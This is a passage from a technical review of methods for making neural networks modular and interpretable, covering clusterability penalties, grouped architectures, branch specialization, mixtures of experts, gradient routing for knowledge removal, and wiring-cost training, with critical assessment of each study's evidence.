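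The same step also works on the sending side. Multiplying the first sending neuron's outgoing weights by 10 and dividing its incoming weights by 10 turns the matrix into rows (300, 10) and (10, 1). $C$ is now 0.998, and the network still computes the same function. In almost any matrix between two ReLU layers, scaling up the weights of one group's neurons on both sides in this way pushes $C$ towards 1, as long as that group has some weight inside it. This holds however much the network depends on the weights between groups.

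Filan and colleagues closed this loophole in their own training, but $C$ has no such protection. Training may not have used the loophole, since the penalty can also raise $C$ by shrinking the between-group weights. Deleting those weights and measuring the loss of accuracy would show how much the network still needs them. Language models such as GPT-2 use smoother activation functions than the ReLU, so the rescaling is only approximate in those models.

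### Keeping one group, removing one group

Golechha and colleagues tested whether the groups had functions of their own by switching them off in two ways. In a keep-one ablation, they set the activations of every group but one to zero, which tests whether the remaining group is sufficient for a task. In a remove-one ablation, they switched off only one group, which tests whether that group is necessary.

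In the penalized CIFAR-10 classifier, some groups were nearly sufficient on their own for certain labels. Group 0 alone did well on ships, and group 1 was both sufficient and necessary for trucks. Group 0 also helped with airplanes and birds, and the researchers suggested that it might respond to pointed front ends. The groups resembled functional modules, but the penalty had not made them more specialized. The July 2025 version compares them with an ordinary network divided in the same way, whose groups also specialized in different labels.

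An ordinary network can produce such results even if its groups have not specialised. The ablations report accuracy separately for each label, counting only the images with that label. Suppose that switching off three of the four groups makes the network answer "ship" for every image. It then scores 100% on ships and zero on everything else, so the remaining group looks sufficient for ships even though it cannot tell a ship from a frog. Any small group of neurons in a late layer will favour some outputs over others, so a few labels are likely to score well by accident. Ruling this out would also require knowing how often the network gives each label to images that don't have it.

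The results from language models are less clear. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on Wikipedia text with four groups. They report that about 30% of samples in the ordinary model rely on all four groups for a correct prediction, compared with about 1% in the modular model. For each sample that the intact model got right, they kept one group at a time and counted how many of the four failed. A count of four shows only that no group was enough by itself, so the sample needed at least two groups, but not necessarily all four.

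Even with that correction, the result is not evidence of specialization. If each group had its own function, a typical sample would need one particular group, and each of the other three would fail alone. According to the appendix that explains the count, the modular model had many samples on which only one group failed, so any of the other three was enough alone, which is redundancy. The same result would appear if the penalized layer had become less important, since information in a transformer can bypass a layer through the shared vector. Switching off all four groups would have tested this, because a prediction that survives without any of them does not depend on the layer.

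The paper also contradicts itself on this experiment. The main text reverses the comparison, with only one or two groups able to solve most samples in the modular model and three or four interchangeable groups solving many samples in the ordinary one. Elsewhere, the paper reports that for 80% of samples no single group in the modular GPT-2 could make the right prediction, a much worse result than the ordinary model's. The 30% and 1% figures are therefore weak evidence.

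Golechha and colleagues found no specialization in the other language models either. They fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma with about a billion parameters on questions from several branches of chemistry, and its groups did not specialize in different branches, with or without the penalty. The model also performed worse with the penalty. They suggest that they may have tested for functions at the wrong level of detail, or that groups specialize only where the features are already localized.

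### Smaller circuits and the missing baseline

The final version of the 2025 paper still reports one benefit, smaller circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that is enough to perform one task. For each CIFAR-10 label, the researchers repeatedly deleted weights whose removal did not hurt performance on that label, then measured the fraction of the network's weights that remained, which they call the effective circuit size. On average, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters than the penalized network's, so the penalty made circuits about 38% smaller. They report similar results on MNIST.

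Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but sparsity alone could produce them. With four groups, the penalty pushes three-quarters of the weights in its matrix towards zero, and weights near zero are easy to delete wherever they are in the matrix.

Golechha and colleagues reply that the penalty affects too few weights to matter. They count 1,024 weights between groups among the network's 271,424 parameters, so removing them all would shrink the network by only 0.37%. That count seems wrong. The penalized matrix joins two layers of 64 neurons, so it has 4,096 weights. The four 16-by-16 blocks within groups contain 1,024 of these, which leaves 3,072 between groups, or 1.1% of the network. The correction does not refute their argument, because deleting 3,072 weights could explain the whole difference in circuit size only if the penalized network's circuits had about 5,000 weights or fewer,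 which is under 2% of the network.

Sparsity could still affect circuit size indirectly. About 97% of the network's weights lead from the convolutional layer into the first layer of 64 neurons, with 4,096 weights for each neuron, so circuit size depends almost entirely on how many of those weights survive pruning. In the ordinary network, each of these neurons feeds all 64 neurons in the next layer, so removing one affects everything after it. In a perfectly divided network, each feeds only 16. If a label does not need one of the groups, pruning can remove that group's 16 neurons and their 65,536 incoming weights, about a quarter of the network.

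This could be a benefit of the block structure. But a network with the same number of near-zero weights scattered at random would also have neurons with few working outputs, and pruning might remove those just as easily. One could separate the two explanations by applying the same penalty to 3,072 randomly chosen weights in the same matrix and measuring the circuits again. Filan and colleagues used a similar control when they compared each network with shuffled copies of itself. Golechha and colleagues compared the penalized network only with an unpenalized one, so they showed that circuits shrank but not that the groups were the reason.

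### Modular addition

The most complete separation came in a task with a known solution. A one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 ("modular" here refers to the arithmetic, and has nothing to do with modules). In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had worked out how ordinary transformers do this. The network represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle proportional to it, such as $2\pi ka/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combines the values for the two numbers with the identity

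$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The result depends only on the sum of the angles. Angles repeat after a full turn, so adding 113 to the sum of the inputs doesn't change the result, and no separate step is needed to take the remainder. Using several values of $k$ makes the right answer stand out from the others.

With the clusterability penalty, the transformer solved the task completely and every component reached $C=1$. Golechha and colleagues measured the strength of each frequency in the network's representations of the numbers and found that the pattern closely matched that of an ordinary transformer. This suggests that the penalized network learned the same algorithm even though its weights were completely divided into groups.

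The researchers argue that the divided network is still easier to interpret, because someone looking for a circuit has fewer possible connections to search. That is true if the groups are fully separate. But the measured frequencies describe how the network represents its inputs, not how the groups divide the later computation. One group might handle one frequency from start to finish, or each group might handle part of every frequency. Only the first arrangement would give each group a function that someone could describe on its own.

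Golechha and colleagues did not count features in any of these networks, so their experiments did not measure superposition within groups or across them. They argue in theory that a divided layer has room for far fewer nearly orthogonal directions, but they left training sparse autoencoders on the modular models to future work. A group of 16 neurons that is sufficient for recognising trucks might have one neuron for each relevant feature, or it might represent many more than 16 features.

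### A withdrawn paper and a later test

The 2025 paper replaced a shorter NeurIPS workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, in which Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) called the penalty an "enmeshment loss" and reported that it produced clusters with "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 labels. Golechha withdrew the workshop paper from its preprint server in July 2025. In his withdrawal note, he wrote that some of the interpretations were incorrect, that the techniques did not scale well in further experiments, and that the corrected results are in the 2025 paper. That paper keeps the original claim about smaller circuits.

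*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), an anonymous submission to the British Machine Vision Conference, separately tests the clusterability penalty as a comparison for its own way of training modules. The researchers trained convolutional networks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, and divided a fully connected layer of 512 neurons into four groups. They recorded which group responded most strongly to each image, then computed the mutual information between that group and the image's class, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. It is zero if the two are unrelated and can reach 1.39 with four groups.

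They also ran an ablation. They assigned each class to the group that responded most strongly to the largest number of its images, then switched off one group at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on that group's classes with the drop on all the others.

| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information | Drop on own classes | Drop on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
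| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.049 | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Competition between groups | 57.8% | 0.649 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The drops are in percentage points. Measured by mutual information, the penalty barely helped, since 0.049 is under 4% of the maximum and differs from the ordinary network's 0.036 by no more than the variation between runs. The same was true in ResNet-18, a larger standard image classifier, and in networks with 8 or 16 groups.

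The ablation results are more favorable to the penalty. Removing a group did about 22 points more damage to its own classes than to others, twice the gap in the ordinary network. In the next layer the gap was 13.9 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. This is some evidence of functional separation, which Golechha and colleagues did not find. But the penalized network divided the classes unevenly among its groups. On a measure that equals four when the groups have equal numbers of classes, it scored 2.5 in the first of these layers and 1.7 in the second, compared with 3.4 and 3.3 for the ordinary network. Most classes therefore belonged to one or two groups, and the average gap may depend heavily on those groups. Removing a group also did more than 15 points of damage to the other classes.

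The groups also did not divide the classes in a stable way. The researchers trained separate networks with four and eight groups, and checked whether pairs of classes that shared a group in the first network also shared one in the second. With the penalty, 21.7% of these pairs did, slightly below the 23.7% expected by chance.

The competing method acts on the activations rather than the weights. For each image, the network keeps only the group with the largest total response and sets the others to zero. An extra loss term encourages one group to dominate for each image and all groups to be used about equally across many images. Training also adjusts the groups' widths within a fixed total. Although training never assigns classes to groups, mutual information rose to 0.649, and classes of a similar kind, such as animals or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as chance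 would predict.

Even so, at the layer in the table, switching off a group was hardly more selective than in the ordinary network, with a gap of 11.0 against 10.6. At the next layer the gap was 18.2, against 6.8 for the ordinary network and 13.9 for the network with the clusterability penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the competing network has only one group active at a time, while the other two use all four. The submission tested which classes each group serves but did not count the features inside a group.

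## Building separate blocks into the architecture

A penalty shrinks the weights between groups of neurons without removing them, and a network can partly satisfy the penalty by rescaling its neurons. An architecture with no weights between the groups avoids both problems, because the groups are separate from the start and training cannot connect them. It is unclear whether the blocks then take on different functions.

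### Counting the weights in a divided network

Fully connecting a layer of $n$ neurons to a layer of $m$ neurons takes $mn$ weights. If both layers are split into $k$ equal groups and each group connects only to its counterpart, each block has $(m/k)(n/k)$ weights. The $k$ blocks together have $mn/k$, or $1/k$ of the original weights. Unequal blocks keep more if each has the same share of both layers. For example, two blocks with three-quarters and one-quarter of the neurons on each side keep $9/16+1/16$ of the weights, or 62.5%.

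In convolutional networks, the equivalent is a grouped convolution, in which each filter takes input only from the channels in its own group. With $c$ input channels, $d$ output channels and filters $s$ pixels wide and high, a layer has $s^2cd$ weights without groups and $s^2cd/k$ with $k$ groups. For 3-by-3 filters and 64 channels on each side, four groups reduce the number of weights from 36,864 to 9,216.

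Repeating the same division over several layers produces parallel branches, which cannot use each other's results until a later layer combines them. In a transformer, every block reads from and writes to the vector that all layers share, so dividing one layer separates only the neurons within that layer.

Building blocks into the architecture doesn't determine what each block computes. The first four-neuron network in the opening section had perfect blocks, but they didn't have separate functions, because the mixing happened before the blocks and the unmixing after them. Any network with ordinary layers before and after its blocks could do the same.

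### Branches that specialized

The best-known case of blocks with separate functions arose unintentionally in AlexNet, an image classifier built in 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues split its first two layers into two branches to train it efficiently on two graphics processors. After training, the first layer of one branch held black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, and the first layer of the other held detectors for broad areas of colour.

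*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) found the same split when AlexNet was retrained, in other architectures with two branches in the first few layers, and in networks trained on a different set of photographs. Dividing the first layer of a small network into four branches produced one for fine black-and-white patterns, one for medium-scale patterns that were mostly black and white, one for medium-scale colour and one for coarse colour.

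They also tested whether such groupings could arise by chance in InceptionV1, most of whose layers have four branches of different sizes. In one early layer, the branch with 5-by-5 filters has 32 of the 256 neurons, and it contained all nine of the neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour images. If features landed on neurons at random, the chance of this would be less than one in $10^8$. In the next layer, the 5-by-5 branch has 96 of the 480 neurons and contained all 30 of the curve-related ones, which would happen at random less than once in $10^{20}$ times.

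The researchers presumably chose these categories after seeing the pattern, so any such probability is too small. But even if they had looked through a thousand categories, the chance of finding one as concentrated as the black-and-white detectors would be below one in 100,000. Random placement is therefore a poor explanation, provided that a neuron's branch did not influence how they labelled it.

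Ruling out chance doesn't show that the branching caused the specialization, because the 5-by-5 branches also have larger filters than their neighbours. Voss and colleagues point out that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features at the same scale, so if filter size explained everything, the 5-by-5 branches should specialize in the same features in both layers. Instead, one specialized in colour and the other in curves. In AlexNet's later branched layers they found only dozens of small clusters of neurons, and weren't confident that these were more than noise.

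The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. If the early part of a branch happens to have slightly more colour detectors, the later part can build better colour features from them. Those features make the early colour detectors more useful, so training adds more of them.

The branches may also expose a division that ordinary networks already have. Voss and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the absolute weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where there are no branches, to find the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate coarse detail from fine. If ordinary networks do have this division, branches worked well in AlexNet because the weights would have been partly clustered without them.

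These results concern features that individual neurons represent, so they don't show how many other features a branch holds. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders, trained on the early layers of the same network, that recovered curve detectors for orientations between those of the known curve neurons. Each of these features must be spread over several neurons, as superposition predicts, although features at right angles to each other could also be spread this way.

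Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied a similar tool to five later layers and found examples of specialization in each, in the 5-by-5 branches and one 1-by-1 branch. These examples don't show that specialization is more common than chance would produce, but they suggest that a branch can have its own kinds of features while its neurons remain polysemantic.

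### Two modules and two digits

The features in early vision may separate unusually easily. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a task that could be divided cleanly between modules, and varied how strongly the architecture enforced that division. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons each, and each module received its own handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module needs only to recognize its own digit and send the other module one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

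The modules were recurrent, meaning that their neurons feed back into one another over several time steps. Every neuron connected to all the neurons in its own module and to a fraction $p$ of those in the other. Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with $Q$, the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected if the connections were shuffled. Here the share inside is $1/(1+p)$ and the expected share is one half, so

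$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

$Q$ is zero for a fully connected network and 0.5 for two modules with no connections between them.

They measured specialization in three ways. First, they trained a separate network to identify each digit from each module's activity. Second, they trained a network to read both modules, then switched off one module and recorded which digit became harder to identify. Third, they held one digit fixed while varying the other and measured how similar a module's activity remained. All three measures showed that specialization was weak even with $Q$ above 0.4 and rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum.

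A $Q$ of 0.4 corresponds to $p=1/9$, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is far more than one bit requires. Nothing in training discouraged the modules from sharing the digits themselves, so they shared more than the task needed. Accuracy also rose with $p$.

Specialization also depended on the environment. It disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because recognizing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. It was stronger when the modules received letters from separate subsets of the alphabet, perhaps because learning to recognize one set helps less with recognizing the other.

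Modules specialized more when resources were scarce, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules mattered most. When both modules received both digits, their size mattered most, and they specialized when a single module became too small to recognize both. A shared output layer, or a bottleneck of five neurons before the output, also increased specialization. Separate outputs reduced it, because one module often came to determine the decision and learned both digits.

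Specialization also changed as the network processed a single input. With many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, the other module began to specialize in it too.

Making modules small enough to specialize could increase superposition inside each one, which would make them harder to interpret. A shortage of neurons pushed the modules to divide the work, but in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a shortage of neurons also produced superposition. Béna and Goodman measured which digit each module held, but not how its neurons represented it, so their results cannot show whether this happened.

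### Letting training assign the work

In Béna and Goodman's network, both modules ran on every input. Many modular architectures also have a gate, which sets how much each module contributes. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested whether ordinary training can learn a good gate. Its artificial data followed several rules, and each input came with a label for the rule that applied. In the simplest version, an input had two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and rule $c$ gave the answer $\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$, with different constants for each rule. Other versions used attention or recurrent networks. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, so a perfect division would give each rule its own module.

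They compared four designs:

| Design | How the work is assigned |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | A single network handles every rule |
| Modular | Each module computes its own weighting from the numbers and the rule label |
| Modular-op | A learned gate sees only the rule label |
| GT-Modular | The experimenters assign one module to each rule |

The measures had to distinguish collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing, from a lack of specialization. For $R$ rules, one collapse score is $1-R\min_m p(m)$, where $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the work. With four rules and four modules, the score is 0 if every module does a quarter of the work, 0.6 if the least-used one does a tenth, and 1 if a module does nothing. A network that chose modules at random would show no collapse, but it would not be specialized. Two measures of specialization were the mutual information between rules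 and modules, and how far the table of rules against modules was from a one-to-one matching. A third tested whether changing how often each rule appeared changed the use of the modules to match.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The design with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, both on data like the training data and on altered data. The fully learned modular design beat the monolithic network, but usually by only a small margin. Its modules specialized more than they would under random gating but far less than assigned modules, and some collapsed. Both problems got worse with more rules, which is where specialization would have helped most. With only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better.

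Showing the gate only the rule label helped with collapse but improved specialization only slightly, so irrelevant numbers in the gate's input could explain only part of the problem. The learned designs can represent every function that the assigned one can, but gradient descent did not find the specialized solution. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, also starts from the point that a modular design does not guarantee specialized modules, and analyses what the data must be like for specialization to occur.

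Béna and Goodman's separability condition may help explain why AlexNet's branches did better. In an ordinary image network, colour and edge features already connect to different neurons in the next layer, whereas recognizing one digit takes much the same skill as recognizing another. The rules in the simplest of Mittal and colleagues' tasks are also similar, since each is a weighted sum of the same two numbers, so one module can partly handle several rules.

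### Blocks chosen by the input

Many large language models use a stronger form of gating called a mixture of experts. A layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them to run for each token (a word or piece of a word). When only one expert runs per token, features in different experts cannot interfere with each other, however the model is trained. Superposition within an expert is still possible.

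*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adapts the toy models of Elhage and colleagues to measure superposition. In one comparison, an ordinary network had six dimensions for 20 features, while a mixture of three experts had two dimensions per expert and used one expert for each input. The ordinary network represented ten features and the mixture eight. With eight features spread across three experts, at least one expert must represent three or more features in its two dimensions, so the mixture still had superposition.

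In a larger comparison, Chaudhari and colleagues used 100 equally important features and varied the number of experts while keeping the total number of parameters the same. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension. Mixtures of experts represented fewer, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. The team suggests that a router can partly take the place of superposition, because a mixture can reserve dimensions for rare features and leave those dimensions idle the rest of the time.

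The mixture-of-experts models had a higher reconstruction loss than the ordinary network at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's suggestion that mixtures may be easier to interpret "without sacrificing performance".

Features also overlapped within individual experts. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions, on 100 features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, meaning without overlap, and another 387 represented only one cleanly. Starting the router with a set of features assigned to each expert lowered these figures to 335 and 382. In a related experiment, each expert cleanly represented only the most important feature or features in its starting set. When every feature was equally important, the experts put all of them in superposition.

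Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little, not that each has its own neuron. Their experts have no activation function on the hidden layer, so the neuron axes have no special meaning. The results therefore can't show whether real experts have readable neurons.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in experts with neurons in the undivided feed-forward layers of ordinary transformers, using 12 real language models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, LaTeX and programming code. For each concept, they picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough for the classifier, the concept probably has a neuron of its own, but if it needs dozens, the concept is spread across them.

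Experts often came close to their best score with one neuron, while ordinary layers usually needed many more. OLMoE, a mixture that uses about a billion parameters per token, beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven billion. Mixtures that used a smaller share of their experts for each token also scored higher. Mixtral, which uses a quarter, did worse than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%, but still beat comparable ordinary models. These models differ in more than their routing, so something else could explain the trend.

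The comparison also gives experts some advantages. Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best one for each concept, whereas an ordinary model offers only one candidate per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent to it. They balanced tokens with and without the concept before this filter, but the main text doesn't mention rebalancing them afterwards. Their score, F1, combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found. On a balanced sample, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets 0.67. If the router sends an expert tokens of which 90% have the concept, the same classifier gets 0.95. An expert's high score may therefore partly reflect which tokens the router sent to it.

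Even a fair score would not prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because the neuron could track one concept perfectly among the tested tokens and still respond to something else in other text. Herbst and colleagues concede that some superposition probably remains within experts and may also occur between them.

The researchers argue that the expert is a better unit to interpret than the neuron. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each expert from the 20 text passages on which the expert had the largest effect. A second model judged whether new passages fitted the description, and the F1 score was above 0.8 for most experts. One expert promoted closing brackets in LaTeX, and another responded to text about the administrative geography of Iran. For 30 experts, the researchers also had a language model write sentences that should trigger the described function, and checked the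 sentences by hand. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. In 80% of cases, the router did not select an expert for sentences written for other experts.

This is good evidence that experts specialize, although it measures how much an expert contributes to a word, not what fails when someone switches that expert off. It also shows what routing adds to the block structure. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, from the previous section, keeping only the most active group for each image likewise tied the groups to classes much more closely than penalizing the weights did.

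### Blocks assigned by labels

Neither a gate nor a router lets anyone decide in advance what each block will learn. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made this possible by using labels on the data to control which part of the network each example can change. The forward computation stays the same. In the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, they multiply the gradient at selected neurons by a mask. For a neuron with activation $a$ and mask $m$, the code replaces the activation with

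$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}$ keeps the value but blocks its gradient. The result always equals $a$, so the output doesn't change, but learning signals pass through only in proportion to $m$. Unlike a block-diagonal matrix, this removes no connections. All the blocks can still contribute to every input.

Cloud and colleagues first tried gradient routing on an autoencoder that compressed handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let images of the digits 0 to 4 train only the top 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. They then trained new decoders to reconstruct every digit from one half alone. The decoder trained on the bottom half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every input from 0 to 4. This is a stronger test than ablation because a new decoder should find information even if the original network did not use it.

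The separation depended heavily on the labels. An autoencoder trained on only half of the digits reconstructs the other half well, so the two sets naturally share features, and ordinary training would be unlikely to separate them. The researchers also put an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers to encourage specialization. Elhage and colleagues found that this kind of penalty removes superposition in toy models, so even if the neurons in each half of the encoding were easier to interpret, routing might not be the reason. Cloud and colleagues did not count the features in either half of the encoding.

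Gradient routing can also give meaning to an axis that ordinarily has none. In a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers routed the learning signal for the token "California" to one coordinate of the shared vector. Afterwards, the output direction most closely aligned with that coordinate was the one for "California", followed by those for related words that had not been routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a number to this coordinate pushed the model towards writing about California. Because the coordinate responds to many places, whether it is monosemantic depends on how broadly one defines the feature.

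Their main application was removing knowledge from a network. They trained a small language model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to the model, routed the learning from selected tokens in these stories to those neurons, and then deleted the neurons. They compared this with DEMix, an existing method that gives each kind of data its own block. Deleting DEMix's forest block made the network worse at forest stories when all of them had been labelled, but better when only some had been, because the other block had trained on all the unlabelled ones.

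Gradient routing still worked with partial labels and beat the usual approach of leaving the labelled stories out of training. The researchers attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled ones. This reduces the errors on those stories, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Absorption requires the blocks to run together, so strict separation can make it harder to concentrate a function in one place. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

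A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, showed the same problem. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text related to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The group therefore fails the usual test for a functional module, because removing it hurt general ability slightly more than the ability it was meant to hold. After a brief retraining on ordinary text, and then on two of the biology passages, the loss was 0.18 above its original level for biology and 0.03 above it for ordinary text. The biology knowledge was harder to recover than general ability, but the neurons had supported much more than virology.

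Labels can also train the gate. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid to either a diamond or a ghost, with a separate expert for each. When a label revealed which square the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned from that attempt, and the gate learned to choose it. On unlabelled attempts, the whole network learned as usual. Using only the diamond expert then produced the wanted behaviour, and with labels on 5% of attempts it performed about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. Mittal and colleagues also found that assigned modules did best, but every input in their experiments had a label.

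Later methods aim for a cleaner separation. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that masking activations also disturbs learning in earlier layers, and that the labelled data can still change the weights leading out of the masked neurons. Its method instead blocks updates to specific weights. It also sets the removable weights to zero whenever the model trains on general data, so the rest of the network must learn to work without them. This addresses the kind of damage Cloud and colleagues saw when they deleted the virology neurons.

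*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) combines labels with an existing mixture of experts. The method freezes everything except the router and the experts it chooses. Text about the hazardous subject updates only a designated set of experts, general text updates only the original ones, and the router cannot choose the designated experts for general text. The original experts already hold some of the hazardous knowledge, which is expected to fade because their training no longer supports it. Deleting the designated experts removes the knowledge from the model only to the extent that it has faded from the original ones.

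## Penalising long connections between neurons

Gates, routers and fixed blocks require choosing the number of groups before training, but a wiring cost does not. It gives each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the loss for each connection, equal to the connection's strength times its length. The penalty is smaller when neurons that work together are close to each other, and any groups that form do so during training.

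The idea comes from neuroscience, where longer nerve fibres use more energy, take up more room and delay signals more. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) used simulated evolution to test whether such costs can produce modules on their own. Its small networks received eight pixels and had to report whether the left and right halves both contained a target pattern. In one set of runs, only correct answers helped a network to reproduce. In the other, a smaller sum of squared connection lengths also helped.

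After 25,000 generations, the median $Q$, the modularity measure that Béna and Goodman used, was 0.42 for networks with a connection cost and 0.18 for those without. The best division of the network into modules separated the left and right pixels in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, one neuron answered the question perfectly for the left half and another did so for the right. This did not happen in any run without the cost.

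But some of that modularity had nothing to do with the task. The penalty also raised $Q$ when the networks had to decide whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which doesn't split into two separate questions. Even among random networks, those with a lower penalty tended to be more modular. A high $Q$ is therefore weak evidence that different parts of a network do different parts of the task. It was also uncertain whether the effect would carry over from evolution to learning, because an earlier study had found it with one learning algorithm but later work did not reproduce it with others.

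### The wiring cost

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the idea to networks that learn by gradient descent and called the method brain-inspired modular training. They place each layer's neurons at equal intervals along a horizontal line and stack the lines vertically. If a neuron has horizontal position $x$ between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer has position $x'$, the length of the connection between them is

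$$d=A\,|x-x'|+y_*$$

Here $y_*$ is the vertical gap between layers, and $A$ sets how much sideways distance matters. The loss becomes

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\Big(\sum d\,|w|+\sum y_*|b|\Big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary loss, the sums run over all weights $w$ and biases $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. With $A=0$, every connection has the same length and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty, which favours networks with few large weights but no particular layout.

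In the experiments on mathematical formulas, $A$ was 2 and $y_*$ was 0.1. A connection straight up to the next layer then has length 0.1, and one from the far left to the far right has length 2.1, so its penalty is 21 times as large for the same weight. For the arithmetic tasks, Liu and colleagues raised $y_*$ to 0.5, which lowered the ratio to 5.

Under plain gradient descent, the penalty pushes each weight towards zero at the constant rate $\lambda d$, however small the weight is. A weight can settle at a non-zero value only where the gradient of the ordinary loss balances this push. A long connection therefore has to be much more useful than a short one to keep a non-zero weight, and useless connections go to zero. The push from Golechha and colleagues' clusterability penalty, by contrast, weakens as the weight shrinks.

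The wiring cost is also harder to lower artificially by rescaling weights than the measure $C$. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias contribute $I$ to the cost and its outgoing weights contribute $O$. Multiplying the incoming side by $c>0$ and dividing the outgoing side by $c$ changes the cost to $cI+O/c$, which is never less than $2\sqrt{IO}$. Rescaling can therefore balance the two sides but cannot reduce the cost to zero.

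### Swapping neurons

Gradient descent changes weights but cannot move neurons, so it can get stuck in a poor layout. For example, a useful neuron may sit at the far left of its layer while its inputs and outputs all lie at the far right. To move its function to the right, gradient descent would have to build up a copy there while the original still works, which would raise the loss before lowering it.

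Liu and colleagues solve this by swapping neurons. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the lengths of the connections but not the network's function. Trying every possible order would take too long, so every 200 training steps the method ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and takes the top few (6 or 30, depending on the task). It then swaps each of these with whichever neuron in the layer gives the largest drop in wiring cost, if any swap lowers it. The method can also reorder the inputs and the outputs.

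To see what each component contributed, the researchers trained a small network to compute $x_1x_4+x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4-x_2x_3$ in five ways: with no penalty, with L1 alone, with L1 and a distance-dependent penalty, with L1 and swaps, and with all three. L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network with no visible modules. Adding either the distance penalty or swaps made the network diagram easier to read, and using all three produced the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules. These presumably correspond to the two products, since the outputs are their sum and difference.

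They judged this comparison by eye, which favours swaps. A swap changes where a neuron appears in the diagram but not which neurons it connects to. If the only penalty in the loss is plain L1, which ignores position, swaps should do little except tidy the diagram. They can affect what the network learns only when the loss also depends on distance, because moving a neuron then changes which of its weights are penalised most.

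A pruning test fits this account. The researchers deleted weights from smallest to largest and recorded how the error grew. The full method and L1 with distance did best, ahead of L1 alone, so the swaps apparently did not make the network easier to prune.

### What the modules contained

The clearest modules came from a task with two unrelated parts. The network received four numbers and had to output $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$. After training, it had split into two parallel networks, one using only $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other only $x_1$ and $x_3$. With no connections between them, switching off one part cannot affect the other's output, so these groups are both structural and functional modules. (The diagrams draw each weight with a thickness relative to the largest in its layer, so very weak connections could remain without being visible.)

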